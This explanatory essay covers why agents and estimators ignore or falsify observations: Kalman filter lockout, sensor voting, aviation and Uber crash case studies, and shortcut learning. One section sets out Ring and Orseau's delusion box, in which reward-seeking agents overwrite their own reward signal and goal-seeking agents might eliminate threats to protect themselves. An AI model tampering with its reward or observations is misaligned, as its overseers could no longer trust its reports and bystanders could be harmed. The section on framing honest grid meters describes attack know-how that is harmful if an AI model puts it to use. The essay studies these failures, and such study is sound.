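Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out the assumptions. Getting the information must not use up money or time or make the agent miss other opportunities, and it must not affect anything that the success of the action depends on. The agent must update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility, and it must know beforehand that it will do both. The possible observations must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that the agent learns exactly one of them. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) extends the result to agents that update on uncertain information,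 so doubt about an observation is not in itself a reason to avoid it.

Ahmed and Salow's counterexample uses an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. An observer can judge the direction only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the observer can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar for an even number looks worthwhile, but it loses because 53 is odd. If the hand points to an even number, the observer bets on odd and loses too. Someone who does not look would decline both bets and lose nothing.

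The observer could avoid this problem by working out which number leaves exactly those three possibilities. Ahmed and Salow assume that people cannot always tell exactly what their evidence is, and they acknowledge that philosophers dispute this. The problem is less likely to affect a robot whose sensor returns a definite number, because its software can record that number exactly.

In other counterexamples, the information changes the value of the options. Schwarz describes a reader who could find out who the villain of a crime novel is before choosing between the novel and a biography. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally prefers not to find out. Wheeler argues that in supposed exceptions to Good's principle, learning has a hidden drawback. Learning can have drawbacks for an artificial agent too, for example when processing an image delays its braking.

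Good's theorem also concerns what the agent expects, given its own prior. If the agent wrongly trusts a forged signal, it expects to gain by looking at it but may lose.

### The delusion box

The theorem gives an agent a reason to look if it values states of the world. An agent that values the observations themselves may do better, by its own measure, if it falsifies them. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analyse this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which the agent can program to change any observation before it reaches the agent. They based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no real computer could run exactly, and they present most of their results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

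In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward signal, which in this model is part of its observation and ranges from 0 to 1. With the box, the agent can set the signal to 1 permanently. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, while not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when:

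p > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Even if it expects 0.9, it will use the box once it is about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box | Can it still observe the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum | Yes |
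| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal | Produces those observations itself | No |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence | No |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Avoids using it consistently | Yes |

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents come close to rejecting everything, because they have arranged for none of their observations to come from the world. They still accept every observation they receive.

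These agents might still have a reason to observe the world first. Ring and Orseau consider a version in which the environment can rewrite an agent's code. A goal-seeking agent might then try to make itself safe before using the box, which it could do by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. So an agent that wants to blind itself could still harm the people around it.

### Valuing the world instead of the observation

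In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes model-based utility functions as a remedy. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then assigns value to the state of the world that it infers from the model and its observations. A delivery robot designed this way would value the parcel's arrival. If it forged a picture of a delivered parcel, its model would still predict that the parcel was in its basket.

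Hibbard demonstrates the effect in a small artificial world with three variables, each either true or false. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations. It guesses correctly 99% of the time if it keeps observing the world, but only 50% of the time if it permanently overwrites its observations. An agent that maximises its score therefore leaves its observations alone.

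This depends on the agent having learned an accurate model. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

He also points out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would have no incentive to keep observing, because it could predict everything without looking. He does not consider this a problem in practice, because chance plays a fundamental part in our universe.

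But the agent's incentive depends on its model, which may understate the probability of rare events. Suppose the corridor robot's designers set the probability of an obstacle at 1 in a billion per check, when it is really 1 in 10,000. The robot then calculates that driving without its sensor has an expected loss of a millionth of a unit per check. If the power or time the sensor uses is worth more than that, the robot maximises its expected utility by switching the sensor off, and so loses the readings that could have corrected its estimate.

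## How does an estimator come to shut out its own sensors?

An agent can lose the use of a sensor that is still switched on. This can happen when the arithmetic in its estimator, the software that turns readings into a belief state, gives correct readings almost no weight or marks them as errors. A very common estimator is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. Navigation systems typically contain one, according to the US Navy report *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019).

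### Predict, compare, correct

Suppose the delivery robot is parked in its corridor. Radio beacons measure its position along the corridor ten times a second, with a typical error of 1 metre. The filter stores an estimate of the position and its own calculation of that estimate's variance. It handles each reading in three steps:

1. Predict. The filter works out where the robot should be now, which for a parked robot is where it was before. It also adds a drift variance, Q, to the stored variance, to allow for movement it doesn't know about. The result is P, the variance of the prediction.
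2. Compare. It subtracts the prediction from the reading. Engineers call the difference the innovation.
3. Correct. It moves the estimate by a fraction K of the innovation and reduces the variance to (1 − K) × P.

The fraction K is the Kalman gain:

K = P / (P + R)

R is the variance of the sensor noise, which is 1 square metre for the beacons. If P is also 1, the gain is one half and the estimate moves halfway to the reading. If P is 0.01, a reading 10 metres away moves the estimate by about 10 centimetres.

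This weighting minimises the average squared error if P and R are right, but the filter cannot measure its own error. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from the manual of an open-source autopilot for drones, explains that the size of the correction depends on the assumed ratio between the error in the estimate and the error in the measurement. In the basic filter, P depends on the starting variance, Q, R and the number of readings, but not on their values. A thousand readings therefore shrink P by the same amount whether they confirm the prediction or contradict it.

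### Overconfidence

An engineer might reasonably set Q to zero for a parked robot. Each correction then adds 1/R to 1/P. If the filter starts with no information, P is R/n after n readings, and the gain for the next reading is 1/(n + 1), so the estimate is the average of all the readings so far. This works well while the robot stays parked, and after 1,000 readings the typical error is 3 centimetres.

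Now somebody carries the robot 10 metres down the corridor. After m more readings, the average has moved by this fraction of the distance:

m / (1,000 + m)

The estimate takes another 1,000 readings, or 100 seconds, to get halfway, and 9,000 readings to cover 90% of the distance. If the robot had been parked for a day, getting halfway would take another day. The estimator is discounting the readings, but a log would record every one as accepted.

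A drift variance above zero prevents the gain from vanishing. P settles at the level where each correction removes as much variance as each prediction adds:

P² / (P + R) = Q

With Q at 0.01, P settles at about 0.105 and the gain at about 0.095, so the estimate gets halfway to the new position in seven readings. But the typical error while the robot is parked rises from 3 centimetres to 22.

Real filters can be badly overconfident. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) tested four filters that track a vehicle's movement with laser scans. Each filter reports a region that should contain the true position 90% of the time, but all four regions almost never contained it. The filters often lost the vehicle's position on test routes whose geometry gave the scanners little useful information. But even on the routes where they kept it, the typical squared error, measured in units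 of the reported variance, was between 1,000 and 100,000, when it should have been in single figures. The results don't show how many useful readings the filters underweighted because of this overconfidence.

Overconfidence can also arise when the filter estimates P by simulation. An ensemble Kalman filter, common in weather forecasting, runs many copies of a model and uses the spread between them as its variance. With too few copies, the spread tends to be too small. *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026), a study of heat-driven fluid flow, describes how the gain decays as the copies converge, so that later observations lose their influence. Engineers call this filter divergence. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) explains the term as meaning that the error in the estimate stops decreasing,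 particularly because the filter has come to underestimate that error.

### Lockout

A gate can turn a slow response into no response at all. With a gate of three standard deviations, the filter discards a reading if:

|innovation| > 3 × √(P + R)

If the filter's assumptions are correct, this gate removes only about 3 valid readings in 1,000. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, recommends gates for deciding which radar detections belong to which tracked object, because they exclude most spurious detections and keep almost all the true ones. However, the gate's width depends on P, so an overconfident filter's gate is too narrow.

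Suppose the engineer has set Q to 0.01 and added this gate. When somebody moves the robot 10 metres, P is 0.105, so the gate is 3 × √1.105, or 3.15 metres wide on each side. The filter discards the first reading from the new position. Without a correction, P grows by 0.01 at the next prediction, which widens the gate slightly. Leaving out the noise in the readings, the filter will accept one when:

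3 × √(P + 1) = 10, so P = 10.11

number of rejected readings = (10.11 − 0.105) / 0.01 ≈ 1,001

For 100 seconds the robot's position estimate is wrong, and the filter discards every reading that could correct it. Then one reading passes the gate, and because P has become so large, the estimate jumps 9.1 metres at once. Without the gate, the filter would have moved the estimate that far in about 24 readings.

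Noise shortens the wait, since some readings fall closer to the old position. With the beacons' typical error of 1 metre, the estimator has an even chance of accepting a reading within about 560 readings. Larger moves cause disproportionately longer lockouts, because the required variance grows with the square of the distance. By the same calculation, a move of 5 metres locks the beacons out for 168 readings and a move of 20 metres for more than 4,300.

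If Q is zero, the gate never widens. After 1,000 readings, it extends 3 metres on each side and stays there. A reading from the new position could pass only if noise shifted it by 7 metres, which at ten readings a second would happen about once in 2,500 years. If one did pass, the filter would move its estimate by 3 millimetres.

Engineers can make a gate too narrow by tuning the filter only on readings that the gate accepted. They often set R, the assumed variance of the sensor noise, by checking whether the innovations are as large as the filter predicts. Accepted readings exclude the largest innovations, so the sensor looks less noisy than it is. The engineers then lower R, which narrows the gate further. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) measured this effect in 1,200 simulated tracking runs in which every reading was valid. Tuning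 on accepted readings set R about 20% too low, and the filter rejected 9.0% of the readings, compared with 6.4% when R stayed at its true value. Correcting for the missing innovations lowered the rejection rate to 6.1%. The effect is modest here, but it occurs even when the sensor model is otherwise perfect.

Some systems exclude a sensor for much longer than the gate alone would. PX4, another open-source autopilot, checks a drone's downward range finder against its estimated vertical speed, in case a payload is blocking the view of the ground. If the two disagree, PX4 ignores the range finder for the rest of the flight unless they agree again for at least a second while the drone climbs or descends at 0.5 metres per second or more. In the forum thread *Things after EKF2 innovations fail*, a PX4 user gives an unverified account of a drone that flew away after its filter rejected GPS readings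 that looked healthy.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to inflate the variance, which gives new readings more weight and widens the filter's gate. *Structurally informed data assimilation in two dimensions* (2025) explains one way to do this in an ensemble filter: multiplying each copy's distance from the average by a factor α, which multiplies the variance by α². However, the estimate then follows noise more closely. According to PX4's manual, raising the assumed noise of the motion sensors makes a drone more vulnerable to GPS errors.

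Inflating only when readings keep disagreeing avoids some of this drawback but introduces a delay, as *Consistent multi-animal pose estimation in cattle using dynamic Kalman filter based tracking* (2025) found with a filter that tracks cows' movements. *Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation for Material Model Characterization in High-Velocity Impact* (2025) reports that, even with inflation, the spread can collapse before the estimate reaches the true value if the first estimate is extremely wrong.

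The filter can also restart its estimate from the sensor after a run of rejections. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a gate on GPS readings and a reset to the GPS position if the disagreement lasts long enough, usually about 7 seconds. The reset ends the lockout, but it also lets a false signal that lasts that long take over the estimate. PX4 lets the operator choose which error to risk. In its automatic mode, a drone that starts using faulty GPS in mid-flight resets to the false position, which the manual describes as potentially dangerous. In its dead-reckoning mode, the drone rejects faulty GPS, but it also treats valid GPS as faulty if its own estimate has drifted too far.

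Clipping is a compromise between accepting a surprising reading and discarding it. The filter treats any reading beyond the gate as if it lay on the gate's edge. ArduPilot offers this as an option for drones that lose their position because poor data keeps failing the gate, but warns that it makes them more vulnerable to GPS errors. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) reduces the influence of outliers similarly, by raising a reading's assumed noise in proportion to how far it exceeds the threshold.

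The table applies these remedies to the parked robot after a 10-metre move, again leaving out noise when counting the readings.

| Rule | Readings until the estimate is at least halfway | Typical error while parked |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, Q = 0.01 | 1,002 | 22 cm |
| Gate, Q = 0.1 | 99 | 40 cm |
| Gate, Q = 0.01, restart after 7 seconds | about 70 | 22 cm |
| Clipping, Q = 0.01 | 17 | 22 cm |

Clipping's apparent advantage depends on the move being real. A beacon fault that shifted every reading by 10 metres would produce exactly the same readings, so the middle column also gives the time such a fault would take to move the estimate halfway to a false position. With one sensor, a filter that recovers faster from a real move is also misled faster by a persistent fault.

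Keeping rival hypotheses can avoid this trade-off if another sensor is available. The robot could run one filter for the case where it has moved and another for the case where the beacons are faulty, then check both against its camera. PX4 does something similar for a drone's heading. Alongside its main filter, it runs several small filters that estimate heading from GPS and motion sensors, without the compass. If a bad compass heading makes navigation fail after take-off, PX4 resets to the small filters' heading and stops using the compass.

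PX4 can also run several filters on different combinations of sensors and select the most consistent one. Two motion-sensing units and two compasses need four filters, and the maximum of four of each would need sixteen. Each filter takes computing power, but PX4's developers report acceptable performance with four on one common type of processor. Extra filters don't help if they all predict the same readings, or if none of them accounts for what actually happened.

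### When the majority is wrong

With three sensors, an agent can take a vote, for example by using the middle reading. PX4 uses the median when it has three or more motion-sensing units because this isolates a faulty unit faster. If each of three sensors is wrong one time in 100 and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong at the same time about 3 times in 10,000.

A shared fault removes this advantage. Suppose the corridor robot has two laser scanners and a sonar, which measures distance with sound. A crate of clear plastic is ahead of it. The laser light passes through the crate, so the scanners measure 10.0 and 10.1 metres to the end wall. The sonar correctly measures 2.0 metres to the crate. The middle reading is 10.0 metres, and the robot drives into the crate. If 1 crate in 100 is clear, the vote is wrong at least that often, instead of 3 times in 10,000.

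If the software also counts disagreements with the majority as faults, each transparent crate adds a fault to the sonar's record, and the robot may eventually exclude the only sensor that can detect such crates.

### Recovering the true state under attack

Voting only works when the sensors measure the same thing. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out when different kinds of sensors can correct one another. They assume that the system follows known linear equations without noise, and that the attacker controls a fixed but unknown set of sensors and can make them report any value. In a linear system, the sum of two possible histories is also a possible history.

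Software can always recover a system's true state despite attacks on any q sensors if, and only if, more than 2q sensors can distinguish every pair of possible states. A sensor can distinguish two states if its uncorrupted readings would differ between them at some point during the observation period.

Suppose an attacker can control q sensors, and only 2q sensors can distinguish two states. These 2q sensors can be split into two groups of q. If the first state is true, the attacker can make the first group report what it would in the second state. If the second state is true, the attacker can make the second group report what it would in the first. Both attacks produce the same readings, so no software could tell which state is real.

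The count cannot exceed the total number of sensors, so a system can tolerate attacks on fewer than half of them. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this limit, meaning that a system with randomly chosen equations would reach it with probability 1. With five sensors, such a system tolerates attacks on any two.

Real machines are not random, however, and may tolerate attacks on fewer sensors. Suppose a robot has three position sensors and two speed sensors. If two possible states differ only in position, only the three position sensors can distinguish them. That number must be more than twice the number of sensors attacked, so the robot can tolerate an attack on only one of its five sensors.

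The ideal way to estimate a system's state when some sensors are corrupted is to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data, but no known algorithm does this quickly for every large system. Fawzi and colleagues instead used a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. They tested it on a model of an electricity network with 35 sensors, running 200 simulations for each number of attacked sensors. It recovered the true state every time with up to four attacked sensors, and more than 90% of the time with up to twelve. The tests never included an attack on the sensor that measured the angle of one generator's rotor, because the network's state can't be determined without it. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses the harder problem of sensors that are also noisy.

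If an attacker controls more sensors than the system can tolerate, an estimator that searches for the smallest set of compromised sensors may wrongly identify the uncompromised ones.

### Making a good sensor look bad

An attacker can exploit a system's removal of suspect sensors. Suppose five sensors vote and an attacker controls two of them. Those two cannot outvote the other three, but if the attacker can get the system to exclude two honest sensors as faulty, the two false ones become a majority of the remaining three.

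*Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) analyses how false readings can lead an electricity grid's control centre to reject accurate meters. The control centre estimates the state of the grid from many meters, then checks how well the readings fit the estimate. If the overall fit is too poor, it removes the meter with the worst fit, after allowing for that meter's normal error, and repeats the process. This works well for isolated faults, but coordinated false readings can shift the estimate towards the false values, so that an accurate meter fits worst and the control centre removes it.

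To go undetected, an attacker must ordinarily control enough meters that the rest alone cannot determine the state of the grid. Kim and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, making uncompromised meters look faulty halves the number needed and still lets the attacker shift the estimate by any amount. The attack worked in their simulations of two standard test networks, though they assumed an attacker who knows the grid's technical parameters in detail.

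The control centre in the analysis detects bad data and removes a working meter. The remaining readings then fit together again, just as they would if the meter had been broken.

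## What has happened when automated systems discarded good measurements?

In 2008, a shared fault in two of three sensors disabled a safety system on an Airbus A320 off the French coast. Rules for handling suspect data also played a part in the loss of an Air France jet in 2009, a fatal crash of a self-driving test car in 2018 and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. None of these rules was the sole cause of an accident. The best-known account of the ozone hole's discovery is wrong.

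### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

The crew was checking the A320 before XL Airways Germany returned it to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. Three sensors on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. The A320's computers normally prevent this by limiting the angle, even when the pilot pulls the control stick all the way back.

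Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors. *Hands across the sea* (2011), by David and Sartorius, investigators at the French air accident authority BEA, reports that water inside two of the sensors froze during the cruise and locked them in position. The aviation writer James Albright quotes BEA's official report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), which puts the stuck readings at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, although a Flight Safety Foundation summary gives 3.7 for the second. Both values were normal for cruising flight, and they did not change for the remaining 40 minutes.

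The third sensor still worked, but the computers' stall protection did not respond to it. David and Sartorius attribute this to the other two sensors freezing at matching values, but do not describe how the computers treated the third reading. In a similar incident in 2014, two sensors froze on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona, Spain. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the flight computer took two similar values to be correct, so it disregarded the third sensor, which was right.

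The A320's pilots received no warning of the fault because two of the sensors agreed, which the monitoring software treated as normal. The speed display was also misleading. It marked the speeds at which the protections should act, but the computers calculated these from the frozen angles, so the marks were too low and moved down as the aircraft slowed. The pilots had one indirect clue. The aircraft estimated its weight both from the angle of attack and by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. These estimates disagreed, and a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit screen, but nobody noticed it.

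The crew then tested the protections by slowing down until the computers should have intervened. Airbus's manual specifies an altitude of 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew started it at about 4,000 feet. They let the speed fall to 99 knots while they waited for protections that could not activate. At 2,910 feet, the third sensor triggered the stall warning with the same correct reading that had failed to activate the protections.

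The captain increased thrust and lowered the nose, the standard response. But the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the airspeed readings diverged as the aircraft rolled and pitched, and the flight control system also wrongly classified this as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim, and the captain did not adjust the trim by hand. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning, and all seven people on board died.

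The frozen sensors made the protections useless, but the crew had also chosen to improvise the test at low altitude, which left them little room to recover.

On the A321 in 2014, the same kind of fault had the opposite effect. The protection acts at a smaller angle as the aircraft gets closer to the speed of sound, so readings frozen at 4.5 degrees could cross the limit as the aircraft sped up, and the computers pushed the nose down in normal flight. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that the crew regained normal control by switching off one of the air data units. Because the computers had already rejected another unit, this made them leave the mode that included the protection. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, then issued an emergency directive with a new procedure for crews.

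### Air France 447

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. It measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes, the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected.

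The computers correctly rejected these speeds. They had a check for this problem, which looked for a sudden drop in several speed measurements at once. But the cockpit messages listed only the consequences of the rejection, such as the loss of the autopilot, so the pilots had to work out the cause themselves. The rejection also switched off the automatic protection against stalling, which left only the stall warning.

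The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped, although the stall had worsened. The angle of attack was now above 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

The warning stopped because a second rule made the computers treat every angle-of-attack reading as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. The rule's designers wanted to prevent false warnings, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading.

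In effect, the rule treated a low measured speed as a sign of weak airflow. But in a deep stall, air reaches the aircraft from steeply below and forward-facing probes underestimate its speed, so a low reading can be misleading. When the last values were recorded, the aircraft was moving over the sea at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, it was travelling through the air at roughly 150 knots, on a path about 45 degrees below the horizontal. Its nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizontal, so the angle of attack was about 61 degrees.

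The rule also reversed the usual meaning of the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds rose and the warning came back. Someone who judged each action by whether the warning stopped would have concluded that raising the nose helped. The pilots could not check the angle of attack because the A330 did not display it.

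The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit shortly before the warning stopped. BEA concludes that the warning's repeated stops and starts "certainly contributed" to his confusion. However, the two co-pilots had already failed to respond correctly to almost a minute of continuous warning. BEA judges that by the time the captain had taken in the situation, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood what was happening might have recovered. The rule made a correct diagnosis harder when the aircraft was probably already close to being lost.

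Two members of a pilots' forum, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), discussed BEA's recommendation that EASA review how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low. One of them cited a European certification rule, introduced after the accident, that requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack falls to about where the warning began.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

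The software kept reclassifying the woman it had detected, labelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and at one point it predicted that the supposed bicycle would continue along its lane. Her earlier positions would have contradicted both predictions. A person who walks across a road at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 metres sideways in two seconds, which is obvious when positions from the start and end of that time are compared but can't be detected from a single position.

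The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, which was meant to give it time to verify the hazard and look for a way round it, or to let the human operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason.

Like the corridor robot, the car could safely wait only if it could still stop in time. It was travelling at about 43 miles per hour (19 metres per second), and Herzberg was about 23 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 26 metres to stop, so it was already too close to wait. If the brakes had reached that strength immediately, the car would have hit her at about 15 miles per hour. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the impact speed would have been somewhat higher.

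When the delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from impact. Uber had designed the system to brake at full strength only if doing so would prevent a collision altogether. Full braking could no longer do that, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The operator in the driving seat received no alert before that moment. She could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate management of safety risks as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

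### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in ozone above Halley, their Antarctic research station. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s (equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure) to close to 200 by 1984. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not announced the hole first.

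In the popular account, NASA's software threw away the low values as impossible, and the agency discovered its mistake only when it read the British paper. The story appears often in discussions of data analysis as a warning against deleting outliers.

Richard McPeters, a member of the NASA team, has given a different account. The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units as suspect because nobody had reliably reported such low values before 1983. While checking the data in 1984, the team noticed a sudden increase in flagged values from October 1983. The team decided the low values were real and submitted a paper to a conference to be held the following summer, but Farman and his colleagues published first.

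In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), McPeters and his colleague Pawan Bhartia describe one reason for the team's caution. The team compared the satellite's values with those from an independent instrument on the ground at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units. The ground measurements later proved to be wrong, but they had given the team a reason to doubt the satellite's correct values.

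This account comes from the NASA scientists themselves, who have an interest in correcting a story that makes them look careless. But later research supports their claim that the software had kept the data. In 1986, NASA scientists published satellite measurements of the Antarctic decline going back to the start of the mission, which would have been impossible if the low values had been lost. The flags may have delayed the discovery, but a sudden cluster of them was also the first sign that something had changed.

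### Comparing the cases

The table distinguishes errors of belief, in which a system's estimate of the world was wrong, from errors of action, in which the system failed to act on a correct estimate.

| Case | What the rule set aside | Type of error | What the operators could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 888T | The working sensor's angle of attack, for the stall protections | Belief | No fault warning, only a message about weight |
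| Air France 447 | All angle-of-attack readings while measured speeds were below 60 knots | Belief | A stall warning that stopped during the stall |
| Tempe | The pedestrian's earlier positions, then the order to brake | Belief, then action | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Ozone hole | Values below 180 Dobson units, until someone had checked them | Delayed belief | Flags on the suspect values |

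On both aircraft and in the car, the operators could not see that the software was setting aside correct information. Investigators could reconstruct this later because recorders had stored the measurements and engineers could explain the rules. The ozone flags, however, were visible from the start, and the flagged values remained available. The NASA team's response was close to holding the data in abeyance, which is on Chinn and Brewer's list.

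The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software made the opposite error by relying on one faulty sensor. MCAS lowered the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high, but it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. False high readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. If MCAS had compared the two sensors, it could have detected that they disagreed and stopped intervening, but it could not have determined from them alone which was right. A third sensor would have allowed a vote, although two faulty sensors can outvote a correct one, as happened on flight 888T.

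Of the four cases, only the Uber car used learned perception, meaning that its software had learned from examples how to classify what its sensors detected. That software produced the unstable labels. But engineers had chosen the rules that dropped Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed the braking, so Uber could change those rules once investigators had identified them.

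## Why do trained networks act without using what they see?

Uber's engineers could rewrite the rules that failed in Tempe, but many newer robots and driving systems contain few such rules. They use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, to turn camera images more or less directly into movements. Such a network can fail to use a correct observation even though it has no gate and nobody chose to make it ignore anything. This usually happens because of what the training rewarded.

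### How training rewards a shortcut

Many of these networks learn by imitation. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, an expert performs a task while a computer records what the expert observed and did. Training then adjusts the network until its actions match the expert's. If a simple cue predicts those actions, the network can match them while learning little from the observations the expert relied on, a problem researchers call shortcut learning.

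Suppose a car records its driver ten times a second, and in each frame the driver is either accelerating or braking. The driver switches between the two once every two seconds on average, so the action is the same as in the previous frame 95% of the time. A policy that always copies the previous action scores 95% on the recordings, while a policy that based its actions on the road ahead but made mistakes in 6% of frames would score 94%. The copying policy's errors include every frame in which the driver starts to brake. When this policy drives the car, it copies its own last action, so once the car is accelerating, it never brakes for a new obstacle.

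Information theory gives a measure of how much the camera image can add once the network has the cue:

I(action; image | cue) = H(action | cue) − H(action | cue, image)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the expert's action, in bits. If accelerating and braking are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit per frame without the cue and 0.29 bits with it, so the image can add at most 0.29 bits. A faster camera makes copying look even better, because at fifty frames a second the same drive contains 99% repeats and the image can add at most 0.08 bits per frame.

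*APT* (2026) uses the same quantity to explain why a robot might ignore written instructions. If each scene in the training data nearly always comes with the same instruction, the image leaves at most a small uncertainty ε about the instruction. The instruction then adds at most ε to what the image already reveals about the action, so a policy that uses only the image can have an average training loss within ε of the best possible.

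This proves that the shortcut loses little performance, but not that training will produce it. *APT* also argues that the image-only policy is simpler and that training therefore tends towards it.

### Copying the last action

A trained network can mistake an effect of an action for its cause, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A camera in a car films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can match them by braking when the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network that relies on the light won't start braking. If someone covers the dashboard during training, the network has to learn from the road instead, for example from a pedestrian in front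 of the car.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on two simple control tasks and three Atari video games. Some networks received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance, or never matched it. In Pong, the network with the number had a lower error on expert moves left out of training, but it scored worse when it played.

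Real driving data contain similar cues that nobody added. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history had a lower error on recordings, 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove, it covered just over half as much distance as the other network and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although collision counts varied widely.

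A network can find such a cue even without a history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks that received one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command. In the training data, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped in the next frame. Low speed therefore predicts no acceleration, and a network that relies on this may stop and fail to start again. The researchers called this the inertia problem.

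Researchers using a driving simulator counted the trips that failed because the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100. More hours of ordinary driving mostly add more examples of stopped cars that stay stopped. On most tasks, the best overall results came from 10 hours of data.

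Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged the network to detect traffic lights and free road, though some cars still failed to restart. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

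In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) looked for direct evidence of copying. They trained networks to control six simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, from the positions of the joints. One set of positions doesn't reveal how fast the body is moving, so each network received two consecutive sets. Together, the two sets also reveal roughly what the previous action was.

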